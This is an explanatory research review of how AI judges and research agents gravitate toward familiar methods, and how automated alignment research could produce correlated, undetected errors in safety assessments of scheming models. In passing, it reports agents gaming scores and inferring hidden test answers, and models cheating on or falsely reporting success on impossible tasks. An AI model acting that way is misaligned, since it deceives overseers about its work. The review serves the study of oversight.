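To build their benchmark, RQ-Bench, the researchers started with about 200,000 computer science papers posted between January 2025 and April 2026 and kept published papers from the most cited tenth of each subfield. Language models then identified the earlier works that had most influenced each paper, the gaps in those works that it addressed, and its main contributions. Gemini 3.1 Pro used this material to reconstruct the questions each paper had set out to answer, which produced 1,434 questions from 746 papers. People checked 50 of these questions and agreed that the paper addressed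 the question in every case.

Six models read the same earlier works and wrote five questions each. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, how well they addressed a gap, and non-obviousness. The judges assessed novelty only against the earlier works provided, not the whole field. In one setting they scored each question alone, and in the other they scored the paper's question and a model's five questions side by side, without labels.

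GPT-5.5 did best. In the table, a win means that both judges scored at least one of its five questions above the paper's question.

| | Average score of GPT-5.5's best question | Average score of the paper's question | GPT-5.5 wins, scored alone | GPT-5.5 wins, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-obviousness | 2.08 | 1.55 | 27.2% | 49.1% |
| Originality | 2.79 | 2.03 | 38.4% | 46.0% |
| Addressing a gap | 2.98 | 1.98 | 53.2% | 63.4% |

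When the judges scored each question separately, they often gave both questions in a pair the same score. When they compared the two side by side, most of these ties became wins for GPT-5.5. Its loss rate on non-obviousness stayed at about 14%.

Comparing the best of the model's five questions with the paper's single question gives the model a large advantage. If the judges scored all six at random, without ties, one of the model's questions would come first 83% of the time (five in six). The win rates therefore do not show that the judges found a typical model question more novel than the paper's.

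### What the experts preferred

The researchers then asked two experts to compare the paper's question with GPT-5.5's best question in 50 cases, without telling them which was which. The experts assessed only non-obviousness.

| | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
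| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The first expert's preference is too strong to be chance. The second expert chose the paper's question 28 times and GPT-5.5's 19 times, a split that could easily occur by chance. The experts gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, but they would have agreed in about 49% by chance, given how often each of them chose each option. The two judges agreed in 52% of cases, compared with about 47% expected by chance. The study is therefore good evidence that judges and experts leaned in opposite directions, but much weaker evidence that either group can tell which questions are less obvious.

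The method may explain part of the gap. Each judge's result is based on whichever of the five questions that judge scored highest, while the experts had no such choice. This raises GPT-5.5's share among the judges, but it cannot explain why the first expert so strongly preferred the paper's question.

Gemini worded the papers' questions with the finished papers available, so the comparison is between directions that people had pursued and directions that a model proposed, not between human and model writing. Because the papers were highly cited, the human directions had already proved successful. As a judge, Gemini usually chose GPT-5.5's questions over those it had worded itself, so a simple preference for its own text is unlikely to explain the result.

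### Narrow questions

The experts said many of the model's questions were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier works. Suppose, for example, that an earlier paper presents a method for training models to give shorter answers by penalizing length. A narrow question would be whether the method still works with half the penalty, while a broader one would be how a model could learn when a short answer is enough.

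Sinhahajari and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each question was to the contributions of the earlier works. All six models' questions were less similar than the papers' questions, although narrow questions might be expected to be more similar. For questions based on a single earlier work, the papers' questions scored 0.612 and GPT-5.5's scored 0.590, and the gap was wider on a second similarity measure. Narrow questions may be less similar because they add details and conditions that the earlier work never mentioned. An automatic measure that treats distance from earlier work as novelty would therefore have favored the models too.

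The judges could recognize narrowness when asked about it directly. On a 0-to-3 scale of how much a question depends on the earlier work's own method or results, GPT-5.5's least dependent question averaged 1.17 and the papers' questions averaged 0.47. In the 50 cases the experts assessed, Gemini found the paper's question less dependent in 82% and DeepSeek in 90%.

The evidence is weak for the researchers' conclusion that narrowness closely tracks what the experts meant by obviousness. The judges' verdicts on narrowness matched the first expert's verdicts on non-obviousness in 72% to 76% of cases and the second expert's in 46% to 50%. Always choosing the paper's question would have matched the two experts in 78% and 56% of cases, respectively. The narrowness scores give the same overall winner as the experts' verdicts, but they do not help predict the experts' choices in individual cases.

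The prompt's instructions caused some of the narrowness. When the researchers removed constraints from the prompt, Gemini rated its own questions as broad as the papers' questions. But it gave these broader questions lower scores than the earlier ones for originality (1.90 versus 2.39) and non-obviousness (1.46 versus 1.81). An automated research system that chose questions by scores like these could end up favoring narrow ones.

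### Reviews of whole papers

AI reviewers can also rely too much on what authors say about their own work. In *NovBench* (2026), GPT-4o and a specialized reviewing model based their positive comments almost entirely on the contributions claimed in each paper, and sometimes exaggerated those contributions.

Some AI reviewers, however, are less generous than human reviewers. *PRISM* (2026) examined the claims that reviews made about novelty. Human reviewers called the contribution novel in 62% of their claims, compared with 83% for one AI reviewer, SEA, and 41% for another, DeepReview. *PRISM* also checked these claims against published literature and found that SEA's were the best supported. But a reviewer can score well on this check by calling most things novel, because a claim that something is new counts as supported when a search finds no close match, while a claim that it is not new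 requires finding the particular paper that came first.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than human-written papers on matched topics. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the AI-written paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments and the AI-written one in 10. Because the sample is small and the pairs were chosen for the AI reviewers' extreme scores, this is weak evidence about typical papers.

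### Do judges favor familiar text?

One explanation for these preferences is that judges favor text they find easy to predict. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text unsurprising:

perplexity = exp(−average log P(token | preceding text))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared how AI judges and people chose between pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The study could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, but most of the open models it tested favored low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the model had written them.

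A predictable answer may also be a better one, so a fair test has to separate familiarity from quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. They used four families of older open models, and no model judged its own answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from a Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other judges. Answer quality cannot explain this difference, because all the judges compared the same answers. Across the four families, having a judge from the same family raised support by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and controlling for human ratings did not reduce the effect.

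Judges also predicted text from their own family better, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Familiarity and preference are therefore correlated, but the study did not vary a text's familiarity to test whether preference changed with it.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested AI judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test, to avoid disputes about quality. GPT-5 wrongly accepted 38.0% of its own failures, compared with an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. Because a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, the study also compared GPT-5 with each of three other capable models, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5 to 12 times as likely to accept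 its own failures as the other model's.

Perplexity did not fully explain this kind of bias. Nine open judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own code among the quarter of samples they found most predictable. Whether a judge identified the code as its own mattered more, with a ratio of 1.88 when it did and 0.72 when it did not. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, the correlation between perplexity and a judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation.

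These studies did not test novelty, and an idea can be written in predictable or unusual prose whether or not it is new. RQ-Bench did not measure perplexity, so familiarity is a plausible but unproven explanation for its results.

The judges may also have lacked the knowledge to see which questions were obvious. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a judgment error and distinguishes it from a judgment bias, in which something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, affects the verdict. Training a judge to ignore tone can reduce the bias, but it will not supply missing knowledge.

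### Why more judges may add little

People often use a panel of judges so that one judge's mistakes don't decide the result. This helps with faults specific to one model. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a majority vote of five models, the bias toward GPT-5's code fell from about 20 times the rate for unrelated models to about 4 times that rate. But a panel cannot correct mistakes that most of its members share.

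The size of the problem depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Record each judge's verdict on each item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' records. If each record has variance σ², the average of n judges has variance:

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent judges, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would vary by the same amount:

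effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 count as about 1.6 independent judges (10/6.4). Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or about 1.7 here.

Two studies measured these correlations on tasks with trusted answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used pairs of answers where one is known to be better, and included newer models.

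| Study | Panel | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Agreement among AI judges can therefore be misleading. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ambiguous items are not the main cause of these shared errors. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous, but the effective number of independent judges rose only to 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

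Choosing models from different companies did not prevent shared mistakes. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Shared training data could explain this, but Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. A panel's effective number measures how much independent information it provides, not its accuracy. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of the three judges from different companies.

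Treating every vote as independent can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a test that assumed independence found a significant difference, but a test that allowed for shared errors did not. For the same reason, several pieces of safety evidence add less confidence if they share a flaw.

Nobody knows the correlation for novel work, because measuring it requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. The formula also covers only random variation. If every judge favors the same kind of question, as both judges in RQ-Bench did, adding judges will make the average more stable but not more correct.

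### Human reviewers and novelty

Human reviewers are not a dependable standard either. Chehbouni and colleagues report that studies of human judgment often leave their criteria undefined or give vague instructions, so evaluators understand the same task differently. This makes an AI judge's high correlation with human ratings hard to interpret, because it is unclear what the people were rating.

People's mistakes may be more varied than AI models'. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the sentence tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate treats people as interchangeable and draws on ordinary language tasks. Experts trained in the same field could share more errors when they assess research.

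*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) offers only slight support for the common worry that reviewers distrust unfamiliar work. Human reviewers tended to give slightly lower scores to more novel papers (correlation −0.10), but also to more conventional ones (−0.13), which does not fit a simple preference for the familiar. Most AI reviewers' scores had weak positive correlations with both novelty and conventionality. All these correlations are so small that the two qualities explain very little of the variation in scores.

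The same study tested how well reviewers could identify papers that later ranked among the top 1% for impact. Human reviewers scored 0.573, and the two best AI reviewers scored 0.600 and 0.526, where guessing would score 0.5. Neither people nor models did much better than guessing. Impact is not the same as novelty, but unlike novelty, it eventually leaves a record that can be used to check reviewers' judgments.

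## What happens when AI does research on problems without precedent?

When AI agents work on a problem with a clear score, they tend to settle on the standard method, which often works. They can also drop it when another method scores better. Nobody has shown what they do without a score, when a standard method that doesn't fit the problem could go unnoticed.

The main evidence comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI agents already do some of this work, and people can't safely check the answers to some of its questions. For instance, nobody can safely give a powerful new model the chance to do serious harm to find out whether it would.

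### Agents that repair known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for ways to train bad behavior out of small open models. The study covered ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), power seeking, deception, jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request) and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in a document or web page).

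For each failure, four agents first wrote a shared literature survey. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, writing the training code and testing the results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip. The five agents posted their results and code to a shared forum.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

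gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. It is zero if any fraction is zero, so a method had to improve the model's score on every benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, math or the ability to follow instructions.

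The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the researchers applied a leading method for each failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the gains persisted. Wider audits, in which another model invents conversations to provoke the bad behavior, also showed improvements for almost every failure. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but none of the reported methods involved cheating.

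The repairs reduced the ability to follow instructions in all ten main runs, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check on general abilities was too coarse to detect this, because it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities. But the researchers submitted written proposals and could not revise them after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so also benefits from luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. It shows that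 agents can search through far more methods than people can, but not that they have better ideas.

### One method for each problem

For each failure, the agents converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods had the model learn from its own answers that did not give in to the user, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each failure.

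The dominant approach varied by failure, and the agents could abandon it. For jailbreaks and hiding uncertainty, they started by training models on examples of good answers, then switched to preference optimization about halfway through, once it scored better.

Some of the convergence may come from the set-up. The agents could not use a stronger model to write training data, which favors methods where a model learns from its own answers. All five read the same survey and could copy the leader's code. Nobody counted how often each method appears in Claude's training data, so the study cannot show how much of the convergence comes from training and how much from the survey and the forum.

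One experiment tested whether a more varied start would help. In some runs on jailbreaks, each of the five agents started from a different human idea, while in others all five started from the same one. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety by entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₈ log₂ p₈)

Here each p is a family's share of 11 neighboring methods in the run. Entropy is 0 if all 11 belong to one family, and it would be 3 if all eight families had equal shares. The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 and those with one at 1.5, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, entropy was about 0.4, close to its value when ten of the 11 methods belong to one family. The human ideas didn't improve the final scores either.

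An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Without guidance, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own predictions. When each agent received a different research direction, their approaches stayed more varied and they reached a higher score sooner. The results may differ from those of the jailbreak experiment because these directions were deliberately vague, while the human ideas for jailbreaks were detailed proposals. The jailbreak experiment is stronger evidence because it repeated each condition seven times, while Wen and colleagues ran one team per condition.

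Models also converge when they have no access to each other's work. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works behind each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They gave summaries of these works to nine models and asked for a new research idea.

| | Ideas in the published papers | Ideas from the nine models |
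|---|---|---|
| Aims to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

Given the same earlier works, a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model produced ideas more similar to each other (a similarity score of 0.83 out of 1) than to the idea in the published paper (0.72 and 0.78). Reasoning narrowed the range of ideas further, raising the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that aimed to connect separate lines of work from 50% to 71%.

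The comparison favors people in one respect, because their ideas came from finished papers, while the models had a single attempt. The prompt also told the models to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages ideas that connect them, although other wordings gave similar results. Chen, Zhao and Cohan conclude that the models start from high-frequency technical concepts, but they measured frequency in the research ideas, not in the training data.

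Scoring ideas one at a time will not reveal this narrowness, because a thousand ideas could each count as novel against the literature and still follow a handful of templates (*Autonomous Research Agents*, 2026). Producing more ideas may partly make up for it, though someone still has to pick out the good ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-written product ideas were less varied than human ones, but that generating many more of them brought their coverage close to the human level.

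### Requiring a new method

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested whether agents could leave the standard approach if they had to. They repeated the search for two failures with an extra rule. An agent could test a proposal only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise, a score meaning that most researchers would not think to try it. Agents whose proposals scored too low could keep submitting new ones.

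| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method, without the rule | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method, with the rule | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Effect of the rule on the benchmark score | Better | About the same |
| Effect of the rule in the wider audits | Worse | Much better |

The agents could therefore propose less obvious methods, but these were not reliably better. The new method for sycophancy did better on the benchmarks, but in the audits it was only slightly safer than no training, so someone who looked only at the benchmarks would have chosen the wrong method.

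The experiment was small, with only two failures, and AI judges gave the novelty scores. On RQ-Bench, AI judges disagreed with experts about which research questions were less obvious. Because agents could resubmit until they passed, some of the increase may reflect proposals that only looked surprising to the judge. The audit results don't have this weakness, because the audits measured how the trained models behaved.

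### Failures without a benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their conclusion to failures that people can already measure. The agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one.

The design of the study also excluded rare failures. The researchers used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9 on it, so that there was room for improvement. The benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 200 conversations has about a 0.2% chance of catching it, but a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

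A single benchmark may not be enough. When the researchers gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and made the model worse on a third. People who have just discovered a failure may have only a few examples of it, so they could easily have just one benchmark too.

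They also need to know which shortcuts to block. In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check reached 21.6. The researchers caught the excessive refusals because they had expected them and set up a check. Wen and colleagues, however, had not predicted any of the shortcuts their agents found, such as working out the hidden answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

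### The argument about undetected errors

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute consider what could happen as agents take over the parts of alignment research that have no score. They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the research, so their argument concerns unintended mistakes.

Before deploying a new model, a developer needs the research to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the model is to be secretly pursuing its own goal. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.

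Research on problems without precedent involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A lack of clear criteria alone does not make a task hard to supervise. People reliably recognize a bus in a photograph, even though it is difficult to write down exact rules for doing so. They have no record of reliably judging whether an honesty test shows how a more capable model will behave once deployed, because they cannot safely observe that behavior. It is also hard to judge how much a set of related studies proves together, or whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

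If people train agents to do research without precedent by approving or rejecting their work, the agents will learn to repeat the mistakes that people approve. Reviewers with the same flaws in their judgment will then miss those mistakes, so the research may look convincing and still contain undetected systematic errors.

Human research contains such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they may be harder to spot in research by agents.

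| Reason | How it makes errors harder to spot |
|---|---|
| Optimization pressure | Training rewards work that reviewers approve, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss |
| Unfamiliar mistakes | An agent may do something that reviewers would not think to check, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of a test to the model that is taking it |
| Correlated research | Agents with the same parameters, training data and training process may make the same mistakes |
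| Volume | A larger body of research can contain more complicated connections between studies |
| Arguments beyond human understanding | Methods for far more capable systems may depend on concepts that people cannot follow |

The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These results show that agents can present failed work as finished, but people caught those cases, so the results are weak evidence about errors that escape review. The last reason concerns future systems. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

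### How correct studies can create false confidence

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goal). If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten will be misleading.

Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a safety team starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a result that is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming after all ten are:

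3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

That puts the probability of scheming at about 0.0017%. Now suppose that after reading the papers, the team still sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong. In that case the papers reveal nothing, and the probability of scheming stays at 50%. The overall probability is:

0.90 × 0.0017% + 0.10 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about 3,000 times the first estimate. A hundred more papers that rely on the same theory would not bring it below 5%, just as adding judges with correlated errors cannot raise their effective number beyond a limit.

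Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be so widely accepted that no paper mentions them. Selecting a few key papers simplifies the connections, but the assessment then depends on whoever selected them, which may also be an agent.

### Where the pull would come in

Bowkis and colleagues mention shared training data as one source of correlated errors, but their argument would hold even if models had no preference for common content. The pull toward frequent examples would make the problem worse, and it suggests what some of the errors would look like.

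One likely error is applying a standard method where it doesn't fit. Suppose a new model deceives people only after several days of work on the same project, while most published tests for deception use short conversations. An agent designing a test may also choose a short conversation, find no deception and report that the model is honest. The test could be well designed and the report accurate about what it found, but the agent would have answered a more familiar question, just as a model does when it gives the seven-crossing solution to a river-crossing puzzle in which the boat has room for everything. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that harder failures may appear only during work that lasts for days.

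*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) predicts that research agents will favor well-known methods and highly cited papers, and will neglect work in other languages or from less visible communities. The paper argues for this prediction but does not measure the effect. The convergence on sycophancy and power seeking is consistent with the prediction, but those problems had a score that could reveal a bad choice.

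Many agents could also share the same blind spot. If ten agents all choose short conversations, their matching results will look like ten confirmations. Agents that review the work may not object, because they would have chosen short conversations too. The similarity between the Qwen and DeepSeek ideas suggests that using models from different companies would not fully solve this.

The pull could also affect the training of AI judges. One proposal for hard-to-supervise tasks is to train a judge on work that people can check and hope that its judgment carries over to work that they can't. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested this with early open models. A judge trained to evaluate Python programs was 84% accurate on American history questions, which looked like excellent transfer. But judges often failed on questions that offered $100 for disobeying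 an instruction, and they typically preferred text that was easy to predict. They seemed to have learned to recognize responses that resemble internet text rather than responses that follow the instructions. On ordinary questions, responses that do one usually do the other, so ordinary tests would not reveal the difference. Current models may do better, but people would have the same difficulty finding out which of the two a judge had learned to recognize.

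Reviewers may miss these errors, such as the use of an unsuitable standard test, because they would have made the same choice themselves. Bowkis and colleagues describe a different kind of mistake, such as an odd file name, that reviewers may miss because no person would make it. No experiment has yet traced the first kind from an agent's choice of method to a mistaken safety assessment, so its frequency is unknown.

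### How well does the argument hold up?

Human researchers follow fashions too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted, despite a lack of evidence, that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. Today's alignment researchers also draw on the standard literature. Their ideas for sycophancy and power seeking scored slightly lower for novelty than the agents' winning methods, even without the novelty rule. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure.

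Human researchers follow fashions too, so it would be wrong to compare agents with an ideal of independent human thinkers. But the published papers that Chen, Zhao and Cohan examined varied more than the ideas from any of the nine models. People in a field also differ in training and experience, and some usually dissent from a fashion. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and there may be no dissenters among them.

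Another reply is that science corrects its mistakes through repeated testing. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This reply is strong for research that produces testable results. For example, when Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production model, it brought no improvement beyond random variation, so an ordinary test was enough to show that the method had failed to transfer.

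Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but say it works less well in psychology. They argue that researchers cannot rely on it for the final safety assessment, because testing a mistaken assessment would mean deploying a dangerous model. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, similarly argues that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes people can safely observe. The disagreement is partly about how much of the work resembles normal science. Repeated testing can correct a faulty experiment on a small model, but it can't safely correct the judgment that a much more capable model will behave the same way.

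Common methods are often right. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the standard approaches improved results on unseen benchmarks for all ten failures, and teams that explored more widely did not score higher. In the audits, the novelty rule worsened the sycophancy result. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a study in which ideas that had seemed highly novel did not hold up when researchers carried them out. Converging on a standard method is therefore not a fault in itself, and forcing every agent to be original would waste a lot of work.

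A method that is usually right can still be dangerous if everyone relies on it. Suppose a standard method works on 90% of problems and an unusual one works on 60%. An agent that knows nothing else should choose the standard method, but if ten agents all do so, they will all fail on the same 10% of problems. When there is a benchmark, the failure shows up as a low score and the agents can switch methods, as they did for jailbreaks. But on problems without a benchmark, people receive ten reports that agree with each other and can't tell from them where the method failed.

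## What reduces the pull or exposes it?

Changing the prompt, the sampling or the training can weaken the pull, but no remedy tested so far removes it. Novel tasks have no answer key to show whether a remedy worked, so overseers also need ways to detect answers carried over from frequent training examples, and to check results without relying on how familiar they look.

### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy is to warn the model that the problem may not be the usual one. Yan and colleagues tried this on the altered problems in RoR-Bench, such as the one about two cars that drive apart and never meet. Some prompts included the original problem and its solution so that the model could compare the two versions. Others included one or five other altered problems with their solutions to show that small details matter.

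| Added to the prompt | Average gain, nine models | o1's score | DeepSeek-R1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 29.9% | 22.7% |
| The original problem | 5.2 points | 38.2% | 28.4% |
| The original problem and an instruction to read literally | 12.5 points | 49.4% | 29.0% |
| One other altered problem | 3.8 points | 34.4% | 27.3% |
| Five other altered problems | 10.3 points | 43.9% | 27.8% |

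Even with the most effective additions, the models scored more than 30 points lower than on the original problems. The instruction to read literally also lowered scores on the original problems. Used alone, it reduced the average across models by only about 3 points, but Gemini 2.0 Pro's score fell from 82% to 44%. Some models became too strict. On a problem about whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and gave no clear answer.

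The gains were larger on problems with no solution. GPT-4.5 rose from 13% to 58% when given the literal instruction and an example of another unsolvable problem, though DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 3% to 11%. However, such an example hints at the answer, and nobody can give that hint when the answer is unknown.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used prohibitions instead, such as "Do not make assumptions about missing information". Accuracy on their altered puzzles rose in all five small open models they tested. The gains ranged from 4.7 points (Llama, from 30.9% to 35.6%) to 10.1 points (InternLM, from 26.8% to 36.9%). Some prohibitions concerned only the format of the answer, so part of the gain may come from answers that were easier to mark.

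They also rewrote 43 open-ended puzzles to narrow down the possible answers. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using a bridge or getting its fur wet. The original question was how the dog did it, and the new one was whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. Writing a question like that requires already having the answer in mind.

People can use the general warnings and the worked examples on novel tasks, because neither requires knowing the answer. But someone has to recognize which familiar problem the task resembles, or find suitable examples. Without a known answer, they also can't tell whether the prompt has made the model more careful or just too strict.

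### Asking for several answers

Another remedy is to ask for many answers and hope that one is unusual. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling to counter the effects of typicality bias. In this method, the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each. The user can also ask for answers with a probability below 10%, which steers the model away from the most typical ones.

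Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a plain request did, by an automatic measure of differences in meaning. It also recovered much of the variety lost in post-training. In one test with poems, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters had a diversity score of 45.4%. After training on preferences, the score was 10.8% with a plain request and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Smaller models gained less variety from the basic method, and the quality of their answers dropped more.

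Some of the benefit comes simply from asking for a list. People rated the variety of pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the probabilities added almost nothing. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that they can even reduce coverage. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the correct answers within 100 attempts when the prompt just asked for all of them, but 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

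The stated probabilities are not reliable either. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) tested models on a collaboration task and found that the probabilities they stated were often overconfident. Estimates from repeated sampling were better calibrated for GPT-4.1-mini, meaning that they matched more closely how often the predictions came true, but for GPT-5.4-nano the stated probabilities were better calibrated.

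Models predict how people's answers will vary better when they state probabilities than when they answer repeatedly. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with people in a large set of psychology experiments. In the text experiments, the median divergence from the human answers was 0.11 when the model stated a distribution and 0.29 when the researchers ran it ten times. Jang and colleagues found a similar advantage on 100 opinion-survey questions. GPT-4o's stated distributions differed from the real results by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people. Varying the option order and question wording between those 100 calls reduced the error to 0.36.

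The researchers could measure these errors because people had already answered the questions. Jang and colleagues point out that without such answers, nobody can verify the model's accuracy for a new population in advance. They add that both of their remedies are limited by the range of answers the model can already produce.

Verbalized sampling has the same limit. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to name American states with probabilities, the average result closely matched how often each state appears in a public training corpus. The method can therefore undo some of the narrowing from post-training, but it moves the model back toward pretraining frequencies, which are also a source of the pull. Suppose the right approach to a novel problem is one in 1,000 of the ideas the pretrained model would produce. A hundred independent samples of those ideas would have only about a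 10% chance of including it. Producing the list doesn't require a known answer, but someone still has to recognize the right idea if it appears.

### Changing the training

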